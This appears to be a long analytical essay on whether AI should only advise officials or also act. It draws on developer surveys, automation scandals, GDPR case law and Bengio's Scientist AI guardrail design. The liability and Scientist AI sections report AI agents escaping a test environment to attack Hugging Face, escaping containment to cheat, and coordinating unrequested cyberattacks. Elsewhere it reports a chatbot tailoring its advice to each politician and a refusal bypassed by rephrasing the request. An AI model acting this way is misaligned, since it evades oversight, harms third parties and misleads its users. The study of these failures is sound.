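The developers reported their own habits, and approving a familiar action without much thought can be reasonable. The researchers excluded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished the questionnaire suspiciously fast. But one finding suggests a practical improvement. Developers who inspected a line-by-line list of changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without much thought, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to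 check.

An oracle's answers would look more like plans than permission prompts. Officials would have opinions about a plan to close schools in two cities, and would probably argue with the oracle about it. If the ministry instead asked them to approve every ambulance journey, they would soon approve them automatically. But reviewing a plan would not protect against its leaving out something important, such as the fact that it would move nurses away from measles vaccination.

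### Where developers draw the line

*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studied how much autonomy 448 developers at Microsoft would accept from AI. The developers described in their own words what they did and did not want AI to do. The researchers used three language models to classify the highest level of autonomy that each of 1,535 responses allowed, and checked a sample by hand.

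In 74% of responses, developers would at most let AI do the work and wait for their approval. In 10%, they would let it go ahead unless they stopped it, and in 16% they would accept full automation. For design, planning, mentoring and communication, developers typically wanted no more than suggestions and intended to do the work themselves.

Accountability made developers less willing to let AI do the work, even when they welcomed its suggestions. One explained that "marking my approval puts my name on it". Developers who strongly identified with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions, while those who found the task demanding or had more experience with AI were more willing. These associations were modest, but they suggest that health ministry officials in an outbreak may want to keep control because they feel responsible for people's lives, while their workload pushes them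 to give it up.

Few of these limits are permanent commitments. The answers seem to come from the same 2025 survey as the guidelines in *What Should I Do?* (2026), and agents have improved a lot since then. Microsoft's developers may also be more comfortable with AI than most people.

Developers can also keep the right to approve an AI's work without exercising that right properly. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The Microsoft developers' insistence on approval therefore shows how much formal authority they want to keep, but not how much control they will have in practice.

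The two surveys disagree about how much the type of work matters. Choudhuri and colleagues found that what developers would accept varied widely by type of task. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers actually gave their agents, and found that differences between individuals explained about 28% of the variation and differences between activities only 2%. People may believe in keeping closer control over sensitive work but supervise all their work in much the same way. If so, how closely an oracle's recommendations were checked could depend more on which official handled them than on how dangerous they were.

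The developers most wanted reliability before giving agents more autonomy. But in 59% of the answers, they also asked for limits on what agents could do, a clear view of what agents were doing, or a way to undo it. Of these, only the limits and the ability to undo protect a user who isn't paying attention.

### Delegation in ordinary conversations

Most people use AI through chat rather than through coding agents. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, distinguishes conversations in which users delegate from those in which they collaborate. The September 2025 report found that the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

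The apparently steady shift towards delegation did not last. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers a week in February 2026, reports that collaborative use of the chat product had risen slightly since November. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks, and more likely to work through several versions with Claude.

This seems to contradict the finding that experienced Claude Code users delegate more. One likely reason is that coding work was moving from chat to Claude Code and the API. When users move the work they delegate most out of chat, their remaining chats look more collaborative even if their habits haven't changed. But automation also fell sharply in the API data, so the evidence doesn't show a simple trend in either direction.

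The reports also measure how much of a task users delegate, rather than how much authority to act they give the AI. A user who tells a chatbot to write a whole letter delegates more of the thinking than one who edits every paragraph with it, but both still decide whether to send the letter.

The product people use seems to affect how much they delegate. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared Claude Code with its chat product and Cowork, an agent for office work. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single request.

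Claude Code sessions used the most capable models more often, but they still showed more autonomy when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. People who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason, so the product may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests that an organisation could change how its staff use an AI without changing the AI. For example, if a ministry let its oracle carry out tasks as well as give advice, officials might soon ask it fewer questions.

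The June report also linked about 9,700 people's usage records to their survey answers. Compared with other respondents, those who delegated the most thought AI could do more of their work and were more optimistic about its effect on their pay and job security. They may have learned what AI could do by delegating, or they may have delegated more because they already believed in it. The sample was far from typical, since about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics (against 4% of American workers) and only 12% were women.

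### Work outside coding

Software engineering accounted for almost half of agents' actions on Anthropic's API in early 2026, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of all the agents' actions were irreversible. Programmers can run code to see whether it works and can usually restore an earlier version if it doesn't. Officials who decide who gets a vaccine first have neither advantage, so they may be slower to delegate.

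Usage logs are even less informative about advice than about agents. They can show that an official asked an AI whether to close schools, but not whether she took its advice or showed it to anyone. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that users followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. For the other two-thirds, the log would look the same whether they accepted the answer, ignored it or checked it in the laboratory.

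Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average.

People may fail to act on ideas that they consider worthwhile. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. A biologist can ask an AI for 50 plausible drug targets in an afternoon, but she still needs cells, equipment and months of work to test them.

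The case for an oracle depends on people checking its output, and checking uses up some of the time that AI saves. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

The survey doesn't show that science is missing out on good ideas. Its respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted keen AI users, and they reported their own impressions. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, though many seemed worth considering. If most were poor, a growing backlog would be a sign that scientists were using good judgement.

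Scientists may also act on AI's suggestions selectively. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. A laboratory that can test only a few ideas may pick those most likely to produce a publishable result and leave strange but valuable ones untested.

Removing human approval would do little to shorten this queue, because most of the delay comes from the experiments. Laboratories would have to let AI run those too. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that machines can so far automate only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. For now, many biologists will keep AI as an adviser because it can't run their experiments.

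## Institutions that moved from advice to automated action, and those that held back

Biologists keep AI as an adviser partly because it cannot yet run most of their experiments. But at brokers and benefits offices, software that recommends a trade or flags a payment can easily place the trade or stop the payment too. Some of these institutions have let software act for years, while others have kept a person in charge of every decision, though that person sometimes lacks the time or information to make it.

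### Financial trading

The first computers on trading desks displayed prices and sometimes suggested trades, and a trader decided whether to buy. Firms later let programs place the orders, because a good price can disappear before a person finishes reading it. People still wrote the rules, set the limits and watched for trouble.

Monitoring did little to protect Knight Capital, an American broker, on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC (2013), the US financial regulator, Knight had left a defective, unused function in its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the market. Staff then made a mistake when they installed new code, and certain orders triggered the old function. The router could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

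Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute during the malfunction. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Nobody could have prevented it by reading the orders, because one person reading 4 million orders day and night, at ten seconds each, would need more than a year.

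People had other chances to intervene. Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error and mentioned the router. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the case, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. Once trading began, the router kept sending orders while engineers looked for the fault. According to the SEC's full order, one attempted repair made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly.

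The SEC fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate controls, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders that had come in. A control like this is also software, and it refuses whatever exceeds a limit that people chose beforehand. The SEC did not ask brokers to go back to approving orders by hand.

If the health ministry let an AI dispatch ambulances, it could protect itself in the same way, for example by capping how many the system may move in an hour. But a cap only stops mistakes that somebody can describe in advance, like too many orders or too much money, so it wouldn't stop a vaccine recipe with a subtle flaw.

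### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, never gave software the formal power to decide who had cheated. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no information about why a score was high. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that could raise it.

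The official was therefore free to clear a family but could not tell whether the suspicion came from a real discrepancy or from a parent's nationality. The civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment mostly disregarded an algorithm's score, but they had a colleague's written evaluation to compare it with.

The tax authority wanted to find fraud efficiently, and politicians demanded tougher checks after news broke in 2013 that a Bulgarian gang had defrauded the benefits system. Officials and courts also read the law so strictly that parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit.

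Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, write in the Taipei Times that about 35,000 families were falsely accused of fraud and that the state took more than 2,000 of their children into care. They blame a self-learning system for the accusations. But many families came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, and the figure for children in care doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the debts. The case is better evidence that officials failed to question suspicions than that the algorithm caused most of the harm.

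Before 2015, Australian welfare staff investigated mismatches between a person's benefits and tax records before demanding money. The scheme known as Robodebt removed that check. Software estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income and calculated a debt, which they then had to disprove. The scheme pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion, and a royal commission later found it "neither fair nor legal". An official who checked each case might have noticed that somebody with seasonal work owed nothing. The Dutch reviewers were supposed to provide this kind of protection but often didn't.

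### Target selection in Gaza

The Israeli army's Lavender system rated how likely men in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In April 2024, The Guardian reported on interviews that the journalist Yuval Abraham had conducted with six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call.

According to these accounts, officers used to investigate each person before approving him as a target, and most targets were senior commanders. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to target junior members as well. There were far too many to investigate one by one, and commanders kept demanding more targets. Officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to rely on Lavender's list without examining the evidence behind each name.

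One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and said that, apart from giving a stamp of approval, "I had zero added value as a human". Officers mainly checked that the target was a man.

The list reportedly reached 37,000 names. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review them all in about 26 eight-hour days, while investigating each for an hour would take more than 18 years of full-time work. If the 90% accuracy figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 names were wrong. Checking that a target was male would catch very few of these errors.

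The army disputed this account. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, that it did not produce a list of approved targets, and that analysts had to examine every target independently. That requirement does not rule out 20-second reviews, but the officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot verify how long reviews usually took.

Time pressure in this case came from the number of targets commanders wanted. A trading firm loses the trade if it waits for a person to approve it, whereas the army could have kept its slower reviews and approved fewer strikes. Institutions can therefore create the time pressure that makes human review seem too slow.

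### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates' (UAE) declared policy is to give AI more authority. In April 2026 it announced that it would move 50% of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026) notes that governments had mostly used AI for narrow tasks such as chatbots and predictions. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as saying the AI is for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Computer Weekly reports that he also said "AI is no longer a tool".

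The government's stated reasons are lower costs, higher productivity and faster services, and it also wants to be first. At a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials in May, the minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, warned that governments that fall behind risk a widening gap in capability, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*.

Ministers in the UAE have a personal reason to comply, because the government will assess them partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. They may fear blame for being slow to let AI act, whereas Shulman hoped officials would fear blame for ignoring good advice.

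So far, the government has mostly been preparing. In May it launched four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Although they are called agents, the official descriptions mostly present them as assistants. The customer service agent, for example, helps human staff find information faster. In June, 50 federal bodies began 90-day projects to build agents of their own, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates federal government AI*.

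In September, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (Aletihad, 2026) reported that the first phase had surveyed government services and set priorities, and that ministries would launch their projects in the second. The UAE Cabinet has since approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which ministries can build and run agents. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 17 partners, including Microsoft and Google Cloud, have joined the platform.

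The official announcements from April, May and September don't give the number of decisions that agents make without a person's approval. A government could reach the 50% target by automating password resets and appointment bookings, which would change little about who governs, or by automating decisions on benefits and visas.

The project's motto is "human leads, AI enables", and officials are supposed to keep judgement over consequential matters. But one part of the project aims to make complex decisions ten times faster, according to Aletihad (2026). By Amdahl's law, if officials' deliberation takes a fifth of the time that such a decision needs today, the government cannot make it more than five times faster without cutting that deliberation. Participants at an Oxford symposium made a similar point about agents in general. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert,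 summarises their view that rigidly requiring a human in the loop often defeats the purpose of using an agent.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that an agent's mistake can hurt thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's hurts one. When an agent takes many steps, people may be unable to trace the cause of a mistake, and citizens then have to prove their innocence to a machine. They also object to judging ministries by speed of adoption, which they call "a vendor's metric".

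Their examples come from older, cruder systems outside the UAE, so they are weak evidence about how often current agents would make mistakes. They are better evidence about how slowly institutions correct mistakes. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* adds that the systems will face little oversight in a country without democratic checks and with limited press freedom. Even in the Netherlands, it took members of parliament, journalists and lawyers years to expose the scandal.

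The plan may also achieve less than intended. ORF Middle East's *Roundtable Roundup* describes many UAE services as still isolated from one another, which makes it hard for an agent to work across ministries. In the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency proposed using AI to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. By September 2025, the department's broader efforts had produced few successful examples of automation, according to *AI in Government*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders.

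### Governments that use chatbots for advice

Officials in Germany, Switzerland and the UK use chatbots for research, summaries and ideas, and people then make the decisions. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, examined this practice in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, especially Claude, to structure his thoughts. He describes a problem, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the reply and tries again, usually four or five times. This is similar to how people would ideally consult an oracle AI. But when AlgorithmWatch asked his ministry for the prompts he had written in his official capacity, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots as minister.

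The UK government built its own chatbot, Redbox, which had over 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025, or only about five per user. By October the government was winding it down, partly because commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT. The chatbot's role in government stayed the same after the change of supplier.

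An AI adviser with no power to act can still mislead people. AlgorithmWatch asked a language model to help two German politicians prepare for a hearing and to say which position on AI regulation the evidence supported better. The model favoured strong regulation when the request came from the office of a centre-left politician who favoured it, and caution when the request came from the office of a centre-right politician who worried about the burden on companies. It expressed medium confidence in both answers.

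In another test, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a Swiss university institute, but at 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. Many people would rate it higher coming from the foundation, since an argument that persuades its usual opponents may be especially strong.

These tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch notes that similar changes often made no difference. But they reveal a problem with Shulman's hope that rival parties will converge on what honest AIs tell them. If a chatbot adapts its answer to the person asking, two ministers could each consult it in good faith and end up disagreeing more than before. An official who checked only the facts in her own answer would never discover that it had been adapted to her.

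Government guidance does little to stop officials from approving AI output without properly reviewing it. The UK's AI Playbook (2025) requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and instructs officials to review what the AI produces. Germany's federal guidelines call for human oversight and leave each authority to decide which steps can use AI. The Swiss government's AI competence network goes further and expects officials to be able to justify any decision they base on a generative AI tool. AlgorithmWatch objects that such rules rarely specify what a review involves, so an official who skims an answer and approves it has technically complied.

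Holding back may also be temporary. In November 2026, Irish ministers received a paper arguing that AI should prompt them to rethink how government operates (The Irish Times, *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told*, 2026). Its aims included better services and shorter waiting times, which are similar to the UAE's reasons for using agents.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

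European law gives institutions a reason to keep humans involved in decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

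A bank might try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by letting software refuse loans and paying a clerk to confirm each refusal. European data protection regulators reject this in their guidance, which requires the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision. To enforce that, a regulator has to find out what the clerk really does.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed another loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A loan applicant whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

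The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would have escaped the rule by calling itself an adviser.

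The ruling comes close to giving legal force to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. If officials at the health ministry nearly always followed an oracle's recommendations about which patients should get a new drug, a court could treat each recommendation as the decision. The ministry would then need a legal basis for automating these decisions, even though an official signed every form.

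But Article 22 covers decisions about individual people, and a decision to close every school in a city would probably fall outside it. The Court also did not specify how much a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. Frequent agreement between a lender's decisions and the scores doesn't show whether the lender checks them, so regulators would need to see how it handled inaccurate scores.

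The ruling could encourage automation. If nominal human approval no longer protects an institution, the institution can either have people properly review each decision, which is expensive, or drop the approval and rely on one of the exceptions. A person who objects can then often ask for a human review, but most people never object, and the reviewer may have as little information as the Dutch officials had.

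### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required officials to be meaningfully involved.

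Green first objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. They follow bad recommendations, override good ones and rarely notice when an algorithm is biased. The override studies of judges and hiring managers largely support him.

He also argues that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate. Rules meant to protect the public then help keep a questionable risk score in use, because the government can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the score does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that official for failing to catch the mistake, even though the official has the least control over the system's design.

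Green would therefore require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Under this rule, the Dutch tax authority would have had to test whether its reviewers could recognise a wrongly flagged family without being told why it was flagged. A trial with a few hundred known cases could have shown that they couldn't.

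One reply is that oversight that is poor on average can still be worth having if it stops a rare disaster. The child-welfare hotline and the Nairobi clinics also suggest that oversight can work when people have independent information and enough time, so a government could require both.

Courts can also enforce rules that require real human involvement in decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered claims from Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court found no evidence that this review was much more than symbolic, and it treated the decisions as automated. Without such a rule, the drivers would have had a weaker case.

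Green could accept most of this, since he objects to relying on oversight that nobody has tested. His claim about legitimacy is harder to assess because it assumes that governments would drop some systems if they could not point to a human reviewer. Australia went ahead with Robodebt without one, so lacking a reviewer doesn't always stop a government. His proposal also depends on a public that can refuse, which makes it more useful in the Netherlands than in the UAE.

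### Liability

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

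California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta said he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines". OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, according to Wells's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026) in The Wall Street Journal.

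If Bonta wins, developers will have to count the damage their agents do as a cost of letting them act. An oracle's bad answer would expose its developer to less of this risk, because somebody else would have decided to act on it. But no court has ruled on the allegations. The suit also concerns a company's own tests, so it doesn't settle who pays when a customer gives an agent authority and the agent causes harm.

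Liability also deters companies more than governments. Knight Capital lost its own money within an hour, and its fine was less than 3% of that loss. The Dutch state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, which for 35,000 families would come to more than €1 billion. That money came from taxpayers, years after officials had made the decisions. A minister who expects to have left office by then has little financial reason to be careful.

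Liability can also encourage institutions to have a person approve decisions in name only, as it may in hospitals that want doctors to share the blame. Courts could discourage this by asking how long the reviewer had to decide, what information she could see and how often she had refused.

### Which cases become public

We can't tell from these cases how often institutions move from advice to automated action, because scandals and bold announcements get more coverage than quiet advisory use. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 public agencies use AI, and 190 only ask it for advice while ten let it act. If journalists cover eight of the ten agencies that automate and four of the other 190, two-thirds of the reported cases will involve automation, even though only 5% of the agencies automate.

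Attempts to keep systematic records have a similar bias. The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, lists the UAE's plan as a hazard and notes that nobody has reported any harm. The database would have no entry for a minister who asked a chatbot about the same issues and then made her own decision.

Governments also keep their use of AI advice from public view. After the magazine New Scientist obtained seven questions that the UK's technology secretary had asked ChatGPT, the government rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Advice with very bad results can be just as hard to trace. AlgorithmWatch mentions the theory that the American tariffs of April 2025 came from a formula that several chatbots suggested, but concedes that nobody can prove it.

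Successful automation, like successful advice, can go unreported. A benefits office might start using software to approve simple claims, make few mistakes and never appear in the news. The public record therefore probably understates how often each succeeds, and it is a poor guide to which works better.

Canada requires public disclosure of how its government uses AI, according to Schneier and Sanders. A public register of these uses would help researchers count advisory and automated systems, but it could still list the Dutch risk model as advisory. To find out whether officials or a system made the decisions in practice, researchers would also need to know how often officials departed from the advice and how long they spent on each case.

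## What the evidence means for safety proposals built on AI that does not act

A public register can list a system as advisory even if officials approve everything it recommends. Proposals to make AI safe by having it only give advice have a similar gap, because engineers who limit what a system does still cannot decide how people will use its answers.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed of these proposals is Scientist AI, from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the Montreal organisation LawZero in June 2025 to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

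*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. The proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only by giving probabilities. The paper proposes that scientists use it in research, companies use it as a check on agents, and safety researchers use it to find out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely.

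The research use depends most on people acting on the system's advice. The system would work out which theories fit the data so far, then suggest the experiment whose result would best distinguish between them. For example, if the health ministry did not know whether a disease was spreading on buses or through the water supply, it would learn more from testing bus drivers than from counting more patients. People would run the experiment and add the result to the data. Choosing experiments better would help scientists with a growing backlog of untested ideas, but it would not give them the staff and equipment to run the tests.

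### A predictor with no stake in its answers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the central component of the design, a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. For example, an official might enter the statement that the capital will need more than 600 hospital beds next month, add the condition that schools stay open, and get back 0.7.

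Before training, software would rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. If a newspaper reports that an outbreak began at a market, the data would record only that the newspaper published this claim on a certain day. The predictor would have to estimate from the rest of the data whether the claim is true. A model trained only to continue human text learns to say what people would say, including when they lie, flatter or protect themselves. The rewriting should instead produce a model that estimates what is true.

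The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data and initial assumptions. Developers fix the data in advance and never adjust the predictor according to what happens after people read its answers. Suppose it forecasts a shortage of masks, people start hoarding them, and the hoarding causes the shortage. Rewarding forecasts for coming true would encourage more forecasts of this kind. Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, developers could add the shortage to the data for a later version, as one more event to explain, but they could not reward the predictor for it.

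The rule also stops developers from training the predictor to get its advice followed. A predictor trained that way might flatter officials or exaggerate its forecasts. Under the rule, the predictor would give the same probability whether or not officials had followed its earlier answers. The design therefore protects the predictor's honesty, but leaves its users to work out how to get its advice acted on.

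### The scaffold and the guardrail

The predictor only produces probabilities. A scaffold turns them into something people can use by choosing which questions to put to the predictor, combining the results and deciding what to release. The scaffold includes a guardrail. People specify a harmful event, such as a deliberately started epidemic, and the guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely that event is if the system gives an answer than if it gives none. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer.

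Suppose the answer raises the probability of the harmful event from 1% to 2%. The odds then roughly double, from 1:99 to 1:49. If the designers allow the odds to rise by at most half, the system withholds the answer.

Bengio and colleagues point out that this comparison assumes silence is the cautious choice. It may not be in an outbreak, because the ministry has to decide by Monday whether to close schools, with or without an answer. Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 100 answers multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.05, each might pass the guardrail, but together they would multiply the odds by about 130. Designers would therefore need a limit on the total risk as well as on the risk from each answer.

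The guardrail does some of the checking that would otherwise fall to the person who can refuse the AI's advice. This helps if officials check as badly as the professional testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But officials may check even less carefully once they know software has already screened the answer.

### What the safety bound covers

Training involves chance, so the same method could produce many different predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the probability of the harmful event above a limit people have set. Their main theorem is that, at any stage of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R.

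R is defined by sorting all possible predictors into groups whose members do about equally well on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a major disaster would take many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, a chatbot gradually causes severe mental illness in 100 healthy people, and the guardrail has to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They say the number is only an illustration and the theorem does not assume independence. Real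 mistakes probably would not be independent, since one false belief about what harms people could cause thousands of them.

They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. But nobody can calculate C or R directly. Tests could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small. If C and R are small, the theorem follows in a few lines of algebra, so the case for safety depends mostly on the informal arguments about these two numbers.

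The bound covers only dangers that come from the predictor itself, such as a hidden tendency to understate certain risks. It does not cover people who deliberately misuse an honest predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that somebody builds with the predictor as a component. A ministry whose predictor is perfectly safe in this sense could still give patients a vaccine with a flaw that the existing data do not show, so its officials would have to keep looking for such mistakes.

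Misuse is hard to prevent even when an oracle's owner means well. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said instead that a coworker might do this to them and asked what to expect, it listed the tactics.

Mattsson and colleagues then modelled a defender and an attacker with opposite interests who both receive advice from an oracle that cannot tell them apart. If the advice always lets the defender find her best strategy, an attacker with enough computing ability can always work out his best strategy too. They also found games in which the oracle can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing only part of what it knows, so choosing carefully what to publish can sometimes avoid the problem.

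A ministry can also limit who uses its oracle. But Shulman wanted anyone to be able to ask the same AIs the same question, because this would make good advice common knowledge and expose officials who ignored it. Public access would do little harm if the question is when to reopen schools, but it could do great harm if the question is how somebody might contaminate the vaccine supply.

### Whether a predictor that never acts would be outcompeted

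Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a system which never acts would lose out to agents that can run experiments, look things up and adapt. They reply that the predictor can stay passive while the scaffold or people do the searching, buying or dispatching. The system's goals would then be written in code that auditors can read, rather than hidden in the predictor.

A scaffold that acts on a predictor's answers is easy to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a user who repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal, has software carry out each answer, and feeds the results into the next question.

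The reply therefore keeps the system competitive by giving up its advisory role. Once a scaffold sends out ambulances based on the predictor's estimates, the whole system is an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system can be an agent even if its predictor is not, and they leave the safety of such systems to later work. Auditors may also learn less than they would like from reading the scaffold. For example, a one-page program could carry out whichever plan the predictor expects to save the most lives, and nobody could tell from reading it which hospitals it would close.

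Such an agent could still be safer than one without an honest predictor to check its actions, and the check would be fast. In the ambulance example, the AI's analysis took 5.4 minutes and an official's review took an hour, for a total of about 65 minutes. If a guardrail replaced the official's review and took another 5.4 minutes, the decision would take about 11 minutes. Organisations would have much less reason to skip checking altogether, but the ministry would also find it harder to justify keeping the official.

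Companies may want an AI that guards against their other models' misbehavior more than one that advises them. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's AI as built to "watch, judge, and block" models that the publication's readers already run. Such a check is needed. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent cases in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

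Scientist AI does reduce one danger of officials approving everything an AI recommends. An AI with a hidden goal would choose recommendations that advance that goal, so officials who always followed them would carry out its plan. An honest predictor does not choose its answers for their effects, so officials who follow it blindly mainly risk acting on its mistakes.

This advantage shrinks if officials ask for plans instead of forecasts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of an AI with goals, because a search for the plan that best meets a goal may find loopholes in the safety rules. The ministry would be safer if its officials wrote three plans and asked what each would lead to, but it would miss any better plan they had not thought of.

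### Predictions that change what they predict

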